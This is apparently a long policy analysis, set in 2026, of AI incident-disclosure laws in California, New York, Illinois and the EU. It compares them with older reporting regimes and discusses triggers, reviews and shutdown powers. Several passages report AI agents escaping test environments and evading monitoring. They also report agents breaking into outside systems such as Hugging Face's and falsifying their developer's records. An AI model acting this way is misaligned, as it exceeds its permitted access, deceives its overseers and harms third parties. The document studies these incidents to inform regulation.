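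| Toxics Release Inventory | Yearly releases of listed chemicals, from 1987 | The scale of pollution, factory by factory | Clean Air Act amendments in 1990, under two years after the first figures | Strengthened the case for a bill already under debate |
| Data breaches | Thefts of personal data, from 2003 | Who had lost data, and sometimes how | State security rules, from 2005; no general federal law | Strong in Massachusetts, weaker in California |

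The reporting duties have lasted. In 2006 EPA allowed more factories to file a shorter form for the Toxics Release Inventory, but Congress reversed the change in 2009. No state has repealed its breach law. In 2026 NHTSA decided to keep its crash order unchanged, and most of the 14 comments it received supported an extension. This is consistent with the warning that regulation is hard to remove, although a useful duty would probably last too.

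### Changing behaviour without a new rule

Factories' reported releases of toxic chemicals fell by almost half between 1988 and the end of the 1990s. Some of the drop was probably a response to publicity. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) found that companies in EPA's Toxics Release Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the agency first published the figures. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

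But nobody can say how much of the overall decline the inventory caused. Researchers had no comparable figures from before it began, and because it applied to the whole country at once, they had no group of similar factories that didn't have to report. The new Clean Air Act standards and an international phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals also took effect during the 1990s.

Some of the reported decline was not real. Factories have to report a chemical only if they use more than a certain amount, so a factory that drops just below the threshold appears to have stopped polluting. Bennear (2008) estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* that this could explain up to 40 percent of the decline reported in Massachusetts. Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared factories' reports with readings from EPA air monitors, which didn't always show the large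 reductions that factories reported. AI incident reports could mislead in the same way. A developer might report fewer incidents because its models were safer, or because it had started to classify more incidents as behaviour during a test.

Drinking water provides stronger evidence, because researchers could compare suppliers with different disclosure requirements. From 1998, American water suppliers had to give customers yearly reports on water quality, and the larger ones had to mail them. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts and found that those required to mail the reports cut their total violations by 30 to 44 percent. These suppliers already had to meet binding limits on contaminants, though, so this is evidence that disclosure can improve compliance with substantive rules, but not that it can replace them.

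The best-known estimate for data breaches is much smaller. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimates that disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average. The study used identity-theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. Because states adopted their laws at different times, it compared changes in states that had just passed one with changes in states that hadn't, allowing for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends.

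That figure could be too low, because breach notices may prompt more victims to complain, and companies such as ChoicePoint also notified people in states without a law. It could also be wrong because, as econometricians have found, comparing places that adopt a policy at different times can give misleading results if the policy's effect changes over the years. The figure also doesn't show who prevented the thefts. Companies may have improved their security, or customers may have closed their accounts before thieves could use them. People can't protect themselves from a dangerous AI model so easily, so AI reporting laws would probably reproduce only the companies' part of the effect.

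A disclosure duty could be worth its cost even without a later rule if it made companies slightly more careful. In the worked example, never regulating had an expected loss of 30 and the duty cost 1, so the duty would have to reduce expected harm by more than 1/30, or about 3.3 percent. A 6.1 percent reduction would save 1.8 units, for a net gain of 0.8, much less than the 5.8 units the government gains if it acts on every alarm. There is no evidence yet that AI disclosure laws reduce harm by even 3 percent.

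### The general case for and against disclosure

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) compares disclosure systems ranging from company accounts to nutrition labels. It argues that disclosure works when people can easily use the information in decisions they already make, and when companies notice those decisions and respond. For example, customers see the hygiene grade in a restaurant's window just as they choose where to eat.

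Even that example is doubtful. Jin and Leslie (2003) had found that hygiene grades in Los Angeles reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20 percent. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) collected better data and found no such effect. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began, so illness later fell even in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading. Fung, Graham and Weil's theory may still be right, but this case is a reason to be cautious about any single impressive result.

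Their theory suggests that the published and confidential parts of the AI laws will work differently. Investors, business customers and journalists can read a frontier framework and pressure the company. Only officials can read an incident report, so it will change little unless they act on it.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011) are much more pessimistic in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*. They argue that most people don't read disclosures, don't understand them or can't use them well, and that each new disclosure makes the others easier to ignore. Legislators keep requiring disclosure because it costs the government little and offends few people, but it can replace rules that would work better.

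Their main examples are documents for ordinary consumers, such as mortgage papers and medical consent forms. Few people will read a frontier framework before using a chatbot, but the AI laws don't rely on users reading it. Specialists can read it for them, as the Midas Project did when it challenged the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. The argument about legislators is harder to dismiss, because a disclosure law can be politically attractive whether or not anyone uses the information.

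### What is different about AI

The older systems cover far more companies than the heavier AI duties do. Thousands of factories report to the Toxics Release Inventory and about 110 companies report automated-vehicle crashes, while only a handful of developers have to meet those AI duties. Officials could read every AI report closely, which would be impossible with nearly 10,000 crash reports a year. But they couldn't learn much from averages across so few companies, and a company could more easily argue that an alarming incident was specific to its own model.

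The events that matter most are also much rarer in AI. NHTSA expects about 5,400 reportable crashes of automated driving systems a year, enough to reveal a common fault. AI laws mainly concern catastrophes that may never have happened before. Suppose each of five developers had an 18 percent chance of causing a catastrophe every year, independent of the other developers and of earlier years. There would still be a 5 percent chance, (1 − 0.18)¹⁵, that all five would go three years without one. Three years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that the risk was acceptable. Officials would have to learn from near misses, as aviation regulators do.

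AI also changes much faster than the technologies in these cases. EPA waited nine years for a mandatory reporting rule, but many of the nanomaterials it wanted to know about in 2008 were still in use in 2017. A frontier model can be obsolete within a year. If a safety standard for AI took as long as the one for automated vehicles, it would be based partly on reports about models that nobody used any more. The Clean Air Act amendments and the Massachusetts security law came much sooner after the disclosures that influenced them. In both cases the public could see which companies were involved, whereas the AI laws keep incident reports confidential.

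## Have disclosure laws led to stricter AI rules or delayed them?

California has moved towards stricter rules for AI much faster than regulators did for automated cars or nanomaterials. On 18 September 2026, less than nine months after SB 53 took effect, Governor Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations, and they published them two months later. None has become law yet. SB 53 also may not deserve much credit, because the incidents that alarmed politicians became public without a report under the law.

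### From the August hearing to the September order

At the 10 August hearing, a state official said the Hugging Face attack wasn't reportable. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan of the Assembly's privacy committee said at the same hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company had reached the law's reporting thresholds when the Legislature passed it, according to Mission Local. If she is right, legislators knowingly set the thresholds above anything that had happened by 2025.

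Hugging Face's chief executive had already called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose such attacks. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. It now wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. Nathan Calvin of Encode criticised parts of OpenAI's statement but welcomed this request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers.

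OpenAI asked for a stricter law but proposed a narrow definition of an incident, which would limit how strict the law became. The definition covered conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would count, but the takeover of the German wiki probably wouldn't, since the agents stole nothing. The definition also wouldn't cover agents that falsified their own developer's records without attacking anyone else, although LawAI's proposals would cover many such cases.

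The legislative session was almost over by then, and the definition was still unchanged when Newsom issued his order. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives recent "revelations" as a reason to act. Individuals had apparently tried to use AI to create bioweapons, and AI agents had got around their developers' security and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. Newsom asked the Government Operations Agency to study four possible changes to state law:

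- placing independent verifiers inside large developers' labs for regular audits and evaluations;
- having such verifiers check the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies must already produce;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which verifiers would keep testing;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of losses of control.

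CBS News notes in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* that the order didn't itself require a kill switch. In *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, Kuang (2026) notes that some of these ideas came from the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier, and attributes the change to growing public alarm. Besides the attacks, an Anthropic researcher had just resigned, warning that AI could "kill all humans", and several industry leaders had endorsed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development.

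### What is law and what is only recommended

Newsom had signed two related bills earlier in September. The Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney's bill to assess potential AI safety risks* describes Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 as a framework for independent assessments of AI systems. The bill lets the state recognise independent verification organisations, which can examine models for safety risks. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity.

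The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes an earlier version of the verification system, in which a new commission would write a minimum standard for checking whether a model complied with state law and an advanced standard for models that went well beyond its requirements. The commission would review both standards at least once a year, so they could keep up with the technology better than a threshold fixed in a statute. Only auditors with proven expertise could become verification organisations. By September, the job of setting criteria for these organisations had gone to the Government Operations Agency instead.

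Under the version the committee analysed, a company couldn't be liable solely for failing to meet one of these standards. The new laws also don't appear to make developers hire a verifier, since Newsom asked in the same month whether the state should require it. SB 813 and AB 1405 mainly make qualified inspectors available, and a later law would have to create demand for them.

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends such a law. The state would set baseline safety standards, and companies would need independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Companies would also have to report more kinds of incident and prepare verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Developers couldn't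 rewrite the state's standards the way they can rewrite their own frameworks under SB 53.

The power to order a shutdown depends on good incident reporting. OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents, and SB 53 would then have given it 15 days to report, so the state would have had little chance to stop the attack.

The agency also wants power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. A campaign called AI Special Session objects that the agency could use this power only after such work creates a material risk of catastrophe. It quotes the agency's report: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The campaigners want a cap now because it may be too late by the time the danger is clear, so the plan for stricter rules also faces the evidence dilemma.

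| Measure in California | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| SB 53's frameworks and incident reports | Law, in force since January 2026 |
| SB 813, independent verification organisations | Law; the state must publish application rules and criteria by 1 May 2027 |
| AB 1405, registry of AI auditors | Law; Newsom's order sets a 1 December 2027 deadline for preparatory work |
| Study of on-site verifiers, kill switches and a wider incident definition | Ordered in September; agency reported in November |
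| State safety standards, mandatory outside testing, emergency shutdowns, power to cap recursive self-improvement | Recommended only |
| New bills based on the recommendations | Drafted, not passed |

Even if legislators made outside testing compulsory in January 2027, companies might have to wait months for a state-recognised verifier.

### The next governor and legislature

Newsom leaves office in January 2027. On 23 November he said he would love to call a special session, which would let legislators take up AI bills outside the normal calendar, but added, "I need a partner." Legislative leaders hadn't publicly committed to a session, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026).

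On 1 December Newsom announced that he would issue another executive order the following week, so that agencies could prepare for laws that might pass within months. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* that four legislators, whom Newsom didn't name, have drafted bills based on the November recommendations. Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to pace AI development, and McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations. The new Legislature meets on 7 December, so Wolffe thinks Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will probably decide whether to call a special session.

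Becerra has promised to move quickly on "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) also quotes him as saying that companies "do not get to grade their own safety". His promise covers most of the agency's plan but leaves out recursive self-improvement.

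Becerra took this position only recently. As late as 18 September, neither he nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, had committed to firm AI safety policies, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). Legislators also seem to favour stricter rules. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) describes an October hearing at which they questioned AI executives and asked for broad new protections. But technology trade associations opposed even SB 813, which is much milder than the rules Becerra wants.

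### Did SB 53 cause any of this?

The staged approach assumes that required disclosures will alert the government to problems and that the government will respond. In California, warnings about the attack came instead from Hugging Face, outside researchers and OpenAI's voluntary statements, which is closer to the passive learning that Rinehart recommends. Waiting for events worked fairly well this time because the attack did little lasting damage, but the next one might do more.

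Part of the second stage was also under way before the attack. The Senate had passed SB 813 by 31 votes to 7, and the Assembly committee considered it on 1 July, a week before the main attack began. In its analysis, the committee justified the bill by citing growing support for independent evaluation among companies, federal policymakers and other states. The analysis doesn't appear to have relied on anything companies had reported under SB 53.

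The same analysis describes how Anthropic changed its mind. In 2024 the company expected the law to require some form of outside testing, but thought nobody yet knew which standards to test against. It wanted to build a prototype and learn from it. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that it was "time to go beyond transparency". He called for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and wanted the government to block models that failed.

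Anthropic therefore followed roughly the sequence that defenders of disclosure describe. But Amodei's reason was that once-abstract risks were now "clearly here", which Anthropic could have learned from its own models without a state reporting system.

SB 53 still made California's response easier. The emergency office was already responsible for incident reports, so within weeks a state official could tell legislators how the attack compared with the legal definition. The office then advised on the November recommendations. After the 2024 veto, Newsom's first group of experts took almost nine months to publish its report, while the second group took two months. Public alarm probably explains much of the difference, but the second group could also build on an existing law.

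The law also gave reformers a text to amend. Two of the four questions in Newsom's order concern SB 53 directly: one is about verifying the frameworks it requires of companies, and the other is about widening one of its definitions. The other two questions depend little on SB 53, since SB 1047 had already proposed audits and a shutdown capability in 2024.

The attack exposed a specific gap, and OpenAI, LawAI and Newsom all proposed ways to close it. It's less clear that this gap made stricter rules more likely, because without SB 53 California would have had no reporting duty for such incidents, a bigger gap that would have been just as easy to explain to voters.

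Charlie Bullock of LawAI supports the November plan, though he and Christoph Winter had argued that governments should gather information first and avoid strict rules for now. He called the agency's report "excellent" and praised its guidance on emergency shutdowns. His support is more telling than most because it shows that a prominent defender of keeping options open also favors preparing to use them.

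### The argument that disclosure delayed stricter rules

Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, thinks the state lost time when SB 1047 was vetoed. He told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack. A former OpenAI employee estimated that it would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Calvin said California could have started setting up mandatory audits and requiring companies to take steps to prevent losses of control. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's original RAISE Act, compared the veto to waiting for an attack before planning a response.

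Wiener is probably right about reporting. SB 1047's definition of an incident included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, and it didn't require anyone to have been hurt. But the event also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised some of the same doubts it could raise under SB 53.

It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. The kill switch wouldn't have helped while OpenAI didn't know its agents were loose. An auditor might have noticed the weak monitoring, but the bill's yearly audits would have started only in 2026 and might not have reached OpenAI's test environments by July.

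By the end of 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had called SB 53 a good first step but criticized its lack of outside checks, minimum standards for frameworks and emergency powers. ARI quotes Newsom's own verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened SB 53 after pressure from the technology industry. A weak law delays a stronger one only if it persuades politicians that they have dealt with the problem, or gives opponents of stronger rules an alternative to support.

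New York is the best evidence that disclosure laws have delayed stricter rules, because it dropped its ban on unreasonably dangerous models after California adopted SB 53. The governor had other objections to the original bill and might have weakened it anyway, but with SB 53 she had a ready-made replacement. Illinois is evidence of the opposite, because it started from SB 53 and added independent audits, with OpenAI's support.

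Legislators in 2025 couldn't choose the stricter SB 1047, because Newsom had already vetoed it. Their realistic alternative to SB 53 may have been no law. This is a good defence of Wiener, who accepted the compromise, and of the legislators who voted for it, but a poor one of Newsom, who had ruled out the stricter bill.

Newsom's better defence is that less was known in 2024. Eight members of Congress from California had urged him to veto SB 1047, partly because they considered the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Mission Local calls the Hugging Face attack the country's first disclosed AI cyberattack. Judging the veto only by what happened two years later would be unfair. In the worked example, a government that thinks danger unlikely should prefer disclosure to a strict rule, even though it will sometimes regret the choice.

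But that argument supports vetoing only the strict parts of SB 1047. The bill also required developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents, which suits a government unsure of the danger because it gathers evidence with little burden. The veto postponed those duties by at least a year. If Newsom had been following the staged approach in 2024, he would have had reason to ask for a disclosure bill immediately instead of commissioning a report first.

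Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law's yearly review of its definitions gives this claim some support, although the review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident. California also changes its laws often. If Becerra and the Legislature pass stricter rules in early 2027, those rules will have come about a year and a half after SB 53, a much shorter wait than for most of the older reporting systems.

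Some effects of a delay can't be undone. Wiener himself says "the genie is out of the bottle", because anyone can already download and alter many AI models, a lot of them from overseas. California can't recall those models by adopting a standard in 2027.

### The White House accord

The US federal government never put a general reporting duty for frontier developers into effect, but it has obtained a promise of outside audits. Companies made that promise on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments.

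Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. If the companies meet the December deadline, they will have auditors before California opens applications for its verifiers and a year before Illinois's audit duty begins.

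Few people expected this. On 28 September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) described Congress and Trump as unlikely to act before the November elections, and Trump had called demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy". He signed the accord the next day. Anyone estimating the chance of government action (q in the worked example) would probably have put it too low.

The accord makes it harder to argue that a government needs a disclosure law before it can get anything stricter. But a company that misses the deadline breaks only a voluntary commitment, which is harder to enforce than a statute. A company could also meet the commitment by choosing a friendly auditor and giving it a narrow assignment, unless the January standards prevent this. Newsom overlooked the accord when he complained in November that Trump leaves regulation "up to the companies themselves", though he was right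 that the government hadn't made safety standards compulsory.

SB 53 could make these promises enforceable, because it requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. For example, if OpenAI wrote the accord's audits into its framework and then failed to carry them out, California's attorney general could seek a penalty. But OpenAI could leave the audits out of its framework, or remove them later.

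### If Congress overrides the states

A federal law could stop California's plans before they take effect. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI regulation as part of Trump's spending package, Government Technology reported. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. A moratorium with no federal rules to replace the state ones would have prevented states from collecting evidence through disclosure laws or acting on it with stricter rules.

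Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's draft would override state AI laws for three years. If it passed in early 2027, California couldn't put Becerra's standards into force until 2030. Frontier models change so quickly that much of what the state had learned by 2026 would be out of date by then.

Congress could instead copy SB 53 and make it the country's only frontier AI law. ARI mainly worries that this would make the law's weaknesses hard to correct. California passes hundreds of bills a year and can repair a bad definition in the next session, but Congress can take years to change a law even when most members agree that it needs changing. Even if California's disclosure law leads to stricter rules there, a federal copy could easily remain in place without them. ARI therefore wants any federal law to let an agency adjust which companies and incidents the law covers, set safety standards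 and respond to emergencies.

The Senate draft from September would override state laws too, but it includes substantive rules of its own, so the stricter second stage would happen at the federal level. Its power to block unsafe models would go beyond anything now in California law. Representatives Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, who signed the 2024 letter against SB 1047, still don't regret opposing it. Khanna argues that federal regulation is better, and he wants a national AI Safety Institute to regulate reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful results. A national rule would spare companies from following several different state laws, but more than two years after the letter, Congress hasn't passed one.

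Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's plan, or at least to treat it as a minimum that states may exceed. OpenAI prefers what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws that eventually become a national standard. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wants that standard to include mandatory safety rules and a way to pause development, and expects an opportunity in early 2027. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, is less trusting of the industry, noting that some of the companies now asking for regulation were trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

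Congress has become more interested in regulating AI since the summer. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on an AI bill in September (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found broader willingness to regulate but warned that regulation might not come quickly. If Congress is slow, California has time to pass its own standards first, and Congress would then have to decide whether to weaken rules already in force or let them stand.

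## How can a law make sure that the evidence is acted on?

A disclosure law does little good if legislators ignore the evidence it produces. In the worked example, the chance that an alarm would lead to action had to exceed about 15 percent, or 79 percent for someone who put the danger at 50 percent. Legislators can raise that chance when they write the first law, before anyone knows which company an alarm will embarrass.

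Lawmakers can delay a strict rule until a stated event occurs, set a start date for later duties, set the law to expire, require regular reviews, or allow an agency to update the rules. These options differ mainly in what happens if politicians later do nothing.

### Rules that wait for an event

A law can include a trigger, which is a response that legislators agree on in advance and that takes effect when a specified event occurs. Winter and Bullock suggest such conditional rules as a flexible alternative to ordinary ones. Companies carry on as before unless the event occurs, and if it does, legislators don't have to assemble a majority during a crisis.

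American spaceflight law contains a weak trigger for safety rules, because it allows the FAA to act on evidence of danger but doesn't oblige it to. The 2004 law that barred the FAA from regulating the safety of people on board made an exception for designs and practices that had killed or seriously injured somebody, or had come close to doing so. In October 2014 Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up during a test flight, killing the co-pilot. The FAA doesn't appear to have used the exception to write a safety rule.

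If California wanted a stronger trigger for incidents like those of 2026, it should choose an event that people outside the company can also observe, such as a developer's AI agents entering another organisation's computer systems without permission. The victim will often have its own logs, as Hugging Face did. The threshold could be two such break-ins within 12 months, since a second one suggests that the developer hasn't fixed its controls. OpenAI's agents would have met this threshold in July 2026, when they breached Hugging Face a month after breaching the Australian health portal, though the state would have had to know about both break-ins.

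The director of California's emergency office would have 14 days after learning of the second break-in to decide whether the developer was running the agents and whether they lacked permission. These are questions of fact, so the director wouldn't have to judge whether catastrophic risk had increased. If the director missed the deadline, the law would treat the threshold as met. Companies already put triggers in their own frameworks, such as OpenAI's promise to halt development at its Critical level, but the company itself decides whether it has reached the threshold.

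Once the threshold was met, the developer would have to stop testing agents with their safeguards switched off until an independent evaluator confirmed that the test environment was secure and the monitoring worked. It could keep selling its existing models. The restriction would end after a year unless the director found new grounds for it.

The company could appeal to an administrative judge within 10 days. It might show that the second organisation had agreed to the test, that a customer was running the agents, or that both break-ins were part of one attack. The restriction would stay in force for up to 30 days while the judge decided, because a month without these tests would probably do the company less harm than a third break-in would do to somebody else. Either side could then go to court.

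Counting break-ins gives a company a reason not to look for them. Polinsky and Shavell found the same problem with product tests. Legislators could reduce the problem by counting a break-in twice if the company knew about it and didn't report it.

### Too late or too often

An accurate trigger can still be useless. The table compares three possible triggers for the strict rule in the worked example, where the probability of danger is 0.3, unregulated harm is 100, the rule costs 40 and the disclosure duty costs 1. The figures for the triggers are invented, like those in the example.

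| Trigger | Harm before the rule applies | Chance it fires if AI is dangerous | Chance it fires if AI is safe | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak signals | 10 | 100% | 70% | 35.6 |
| Break-ins | 20 | 80% | 10% | 24.2 |
| Severe harm | 60 | 100% | 0% | 31.0 |

Never regulating leads to a loss of 30, so only the break-in trigger is worth having. The severe-harm trigger never gives a false alarm, but 60 units of harm have occurred by the time it fires. The rule then costs 40 and prevents the remaining 40 units of harm, so the government gains nothing and has still paid for the disclosure duty.

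The weak-signal trigger fires early in every dangerous case, but its false alarms alone add 0.7 × 0.7 × 40 = 19.6 to the expected loss. It would do better than the break-in trigger only if it fired in fewer than about 29 percent of safe cases.

SB 53's loss-of-control category requires a death or an injury, so a trigger based on it wouldn't have fired after any of the known attacks in 2026. But a trigger based on any attempt by a model to get around a restriction might fire at every frontier developer within days. Even break-ins may now be too common for a single one to justify a severe response. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

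Weak signals are more useful when the response to them imposes little burden. An official could respond to one with a list of questions or an inspection, and keep restrictions for confirmed break-ins. The wider incident definitions that LawAI and others have proposed would work better as triggers for questions and inspections than for restrictions.

### Duties with a later start date

Legislators can also write a later duty into the first law and set the date it takes effect. The duty then begins without a second bill unless opponents pass one to stop it, and companies know what to prepare for.

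Illinois has enacted SB 315, which requires large developers to report incidents from January 2027 but not to publish a framework or hire an outside auditor until January 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

The delay gives auditors and companies time to prepare, but it won't help legislators decide whether audits are necessary. The audits begin on a set date regardless of what anyone has learned by then, and the state's first report on incidents isn't due until a year later, in January 2029.

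Setting a fixed start date is risky for expensive rules. In the worked example, a strict rule that took effect later regardless of the evidence would lose 0.3 × 20 + 40 = 46, which is worse than the 40 lost by adopting it immediately. The government would risk the early harm and then pay for the rule even if AI had turned out to be safe. Starting a yearly audit on a fixed date is less risky because an audit costs far less than a strict rule.

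Legislators can also change their minds before the date arrives. The EU has already postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 attributes the removal of the bill's audit requirement to opponents' concerns, even though the audits wouldn't have begun until 2030.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date ends a law unless legislators vote to renew it. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argues that legislatures should generally prefer temporary laws when they respond to newly recognised risks. Dividing the decision into stages lets them use what they have learned by the second vote, and limits the damage if the first law was a mistake. This resembles the staged approach to AI, except that the second decision has a deadline.

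The deadline can fall at a bad time, and a law can then lapse for reasons unrelated to whether its information is useful. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave legal protection to companies that shared information about hacking threats with the government and one another. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, during a deadlock over the federal budget, although renewal had support in both parties. Congress revived it temporarily about six weeks later.

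The effect of an expiry date also depends on who gains if legislators don't vote. If a disclosure law is set to expire, a company that dislikes reporting only has to delay the renewal. Companies protected by an expiring exemption, however, need legislators to extend it. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's draft would create such an exemption by overriding state AI laws for three years. As the three years ran out, companies might accept some federal safety rules in return for an extension.

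But Congress might extend the exemption without asking for anything. It originally set the ban on FAA safety rules for spaceflight passengers to end in 2012, then moved the date to 2015, 2023 and eventually 2028. For AI, legislators should at least have to consider a public report on what officials have learned before they extend an exemption.

None of the three state laws appears to have an expiry date. This prevents an accidental lapse from cutting off the evidence they produce, but it also lets legislators leave the first stage in place indefinitely without another vote.

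### Compulsory reviews

A review clause makes officials examine the evidence on a schedule. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* governs the yearly advice that the state's Department of Technology gives on SB 53's definitions. The department must consider federal and international thresholds and the views of academics, companies and the open-source community. It should also prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a company know before training whether the law will apply. An official register, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first report as due by 1 January 2027 and gives no end date for later reports.

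New York and Illinois require broader reviews. Their agencies' yearly reports must include recommended updates to any part of the law, while SB 53 requires only a summary of incidents from California's emergency office. But the New York and Illinois clauses include the words "if any", so an agency can recommend nothing and need not explain why.

The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that, and to propose amendments if necessary. The AI Office must also encourage reviews of the Code of Practice "as appropriate", but the Act sets no date for them. The Code will have to change well before August 2029, because by then the duties of frontier developers will have applied for four years and companies will probably have replaced their leading models several times.

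In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), McCray, Oye and Petersen looked for American health, safety and environmental programmes that committed to reviewing their rules and also worked to produce the knowledge a review would need. They found few. A leading example was EPA's air quality standards, which the Clean Air Act requires the agency to review every five years. When EPA set its first standard for fine particles in 1997, critics disputed the health evidence, and Congress paid for a research programme that could inform the next review.

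The air quality standards also show that reviews can run late. EPA completed the 1997 review only after the American Lung Association sued it for missing the deadline. The association could sue because the law set a date, which the EU's clause on the Code doesn't do. A review should also draw on research, because a review of SB 53 that relied only on companies' incident reports would miss whatever the law's definition of an incident leaves out.

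A review can be finished on time and still be ignored. Congress avoided this problem when it wanted to close military bases, which almost every member supported in general but opposed in their own district or state. Under a 1990 law, an independent commission drew up a list of closures, and once the president had approved it, the list took effect unless Congress rejected all of it within a limited time. California legislators can currently ignore the definitions that the Department of Technology recommends. The state could instead have those definitions take effect unless legislators vote against them.

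### Letting an agency update the rules

An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change key definitions directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Legislators replaced this power with the yearly recommendations.

SB 1047 shows why letting an agency revise a law's thresholds can be useful. Legislators passed the bill in August 2024 with a threshold of $100 million in training costs. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model. Winter and Bullock report that the final training run for the model it was built on apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure understates what DeepSeek spent because it leaves out earlier experiments, but the gap is still very large. An agency could have revised the threshold within months, while legislators would have needed another bill. Earlier drafts of SB 1047 had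 made the threshold easier to update. Winter and Bullock think legislators added the fixed sum to reassure startups that the bill would never apply to them.

New York's office could probably use its rule-making power to require reports of near misses without changing the definition of a critical safety incident. But *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* lets the office consider adding such requirements without obliging it to add any. A legislature worried about inaction could set a deadline for the office to decide whether near misses should be reportable and require it to publish its reasons.

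An agency can update only the parts of a law that legislators thought to delegate. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold of 10²⁵ operations without a new law, but it can't change the AI Act's focus on models. Winter and Bullock note that this focus has already caused confusion, because it is often unclear whether a company that modifies a model has made a new one, which would bring its own legal duties.

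### What an agency needs

Each of these measures depends on officials who can recognise an important report. Ziosi and colleagues say that how to sort incident information is one of the first choices California has to make. An office with two employees might investigate a report of a break-in the day it arrives, group reports of contained escapes by cause every month, and file the rest. To do that, at least one of the two has to understand how an AI agent gets out of a test environment.

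Governments struggle to hire such experts. Winter and Bullock write that companies can pay them orders of magnitude more. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding its American counterpart gets, but Winter and Bullock think even that is far too little. They suggest a reserve of private experts the government could call on in an emergency. A reserve would be quick to use, but many of the best candidates would work for the company under investigation or its competitors.

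The careers of people who worked on the Carnegie study show the competition for talent. Michael Chen, one of its writers, has joined California's emergency office. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has gone to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the study, is now at OpenAI.

Expertise is of limited use if officials can't ask questions. SB 53 doesn't let California's emergency office demand answers after an incident report. In Illinois, an auditor can see a company's unredacted documents, but the company may black out trade secrets and security details when officials ask for the audit report. An agency needs the authority to question engineers and see the relevant logs, and it needs a place to store the logs securely.

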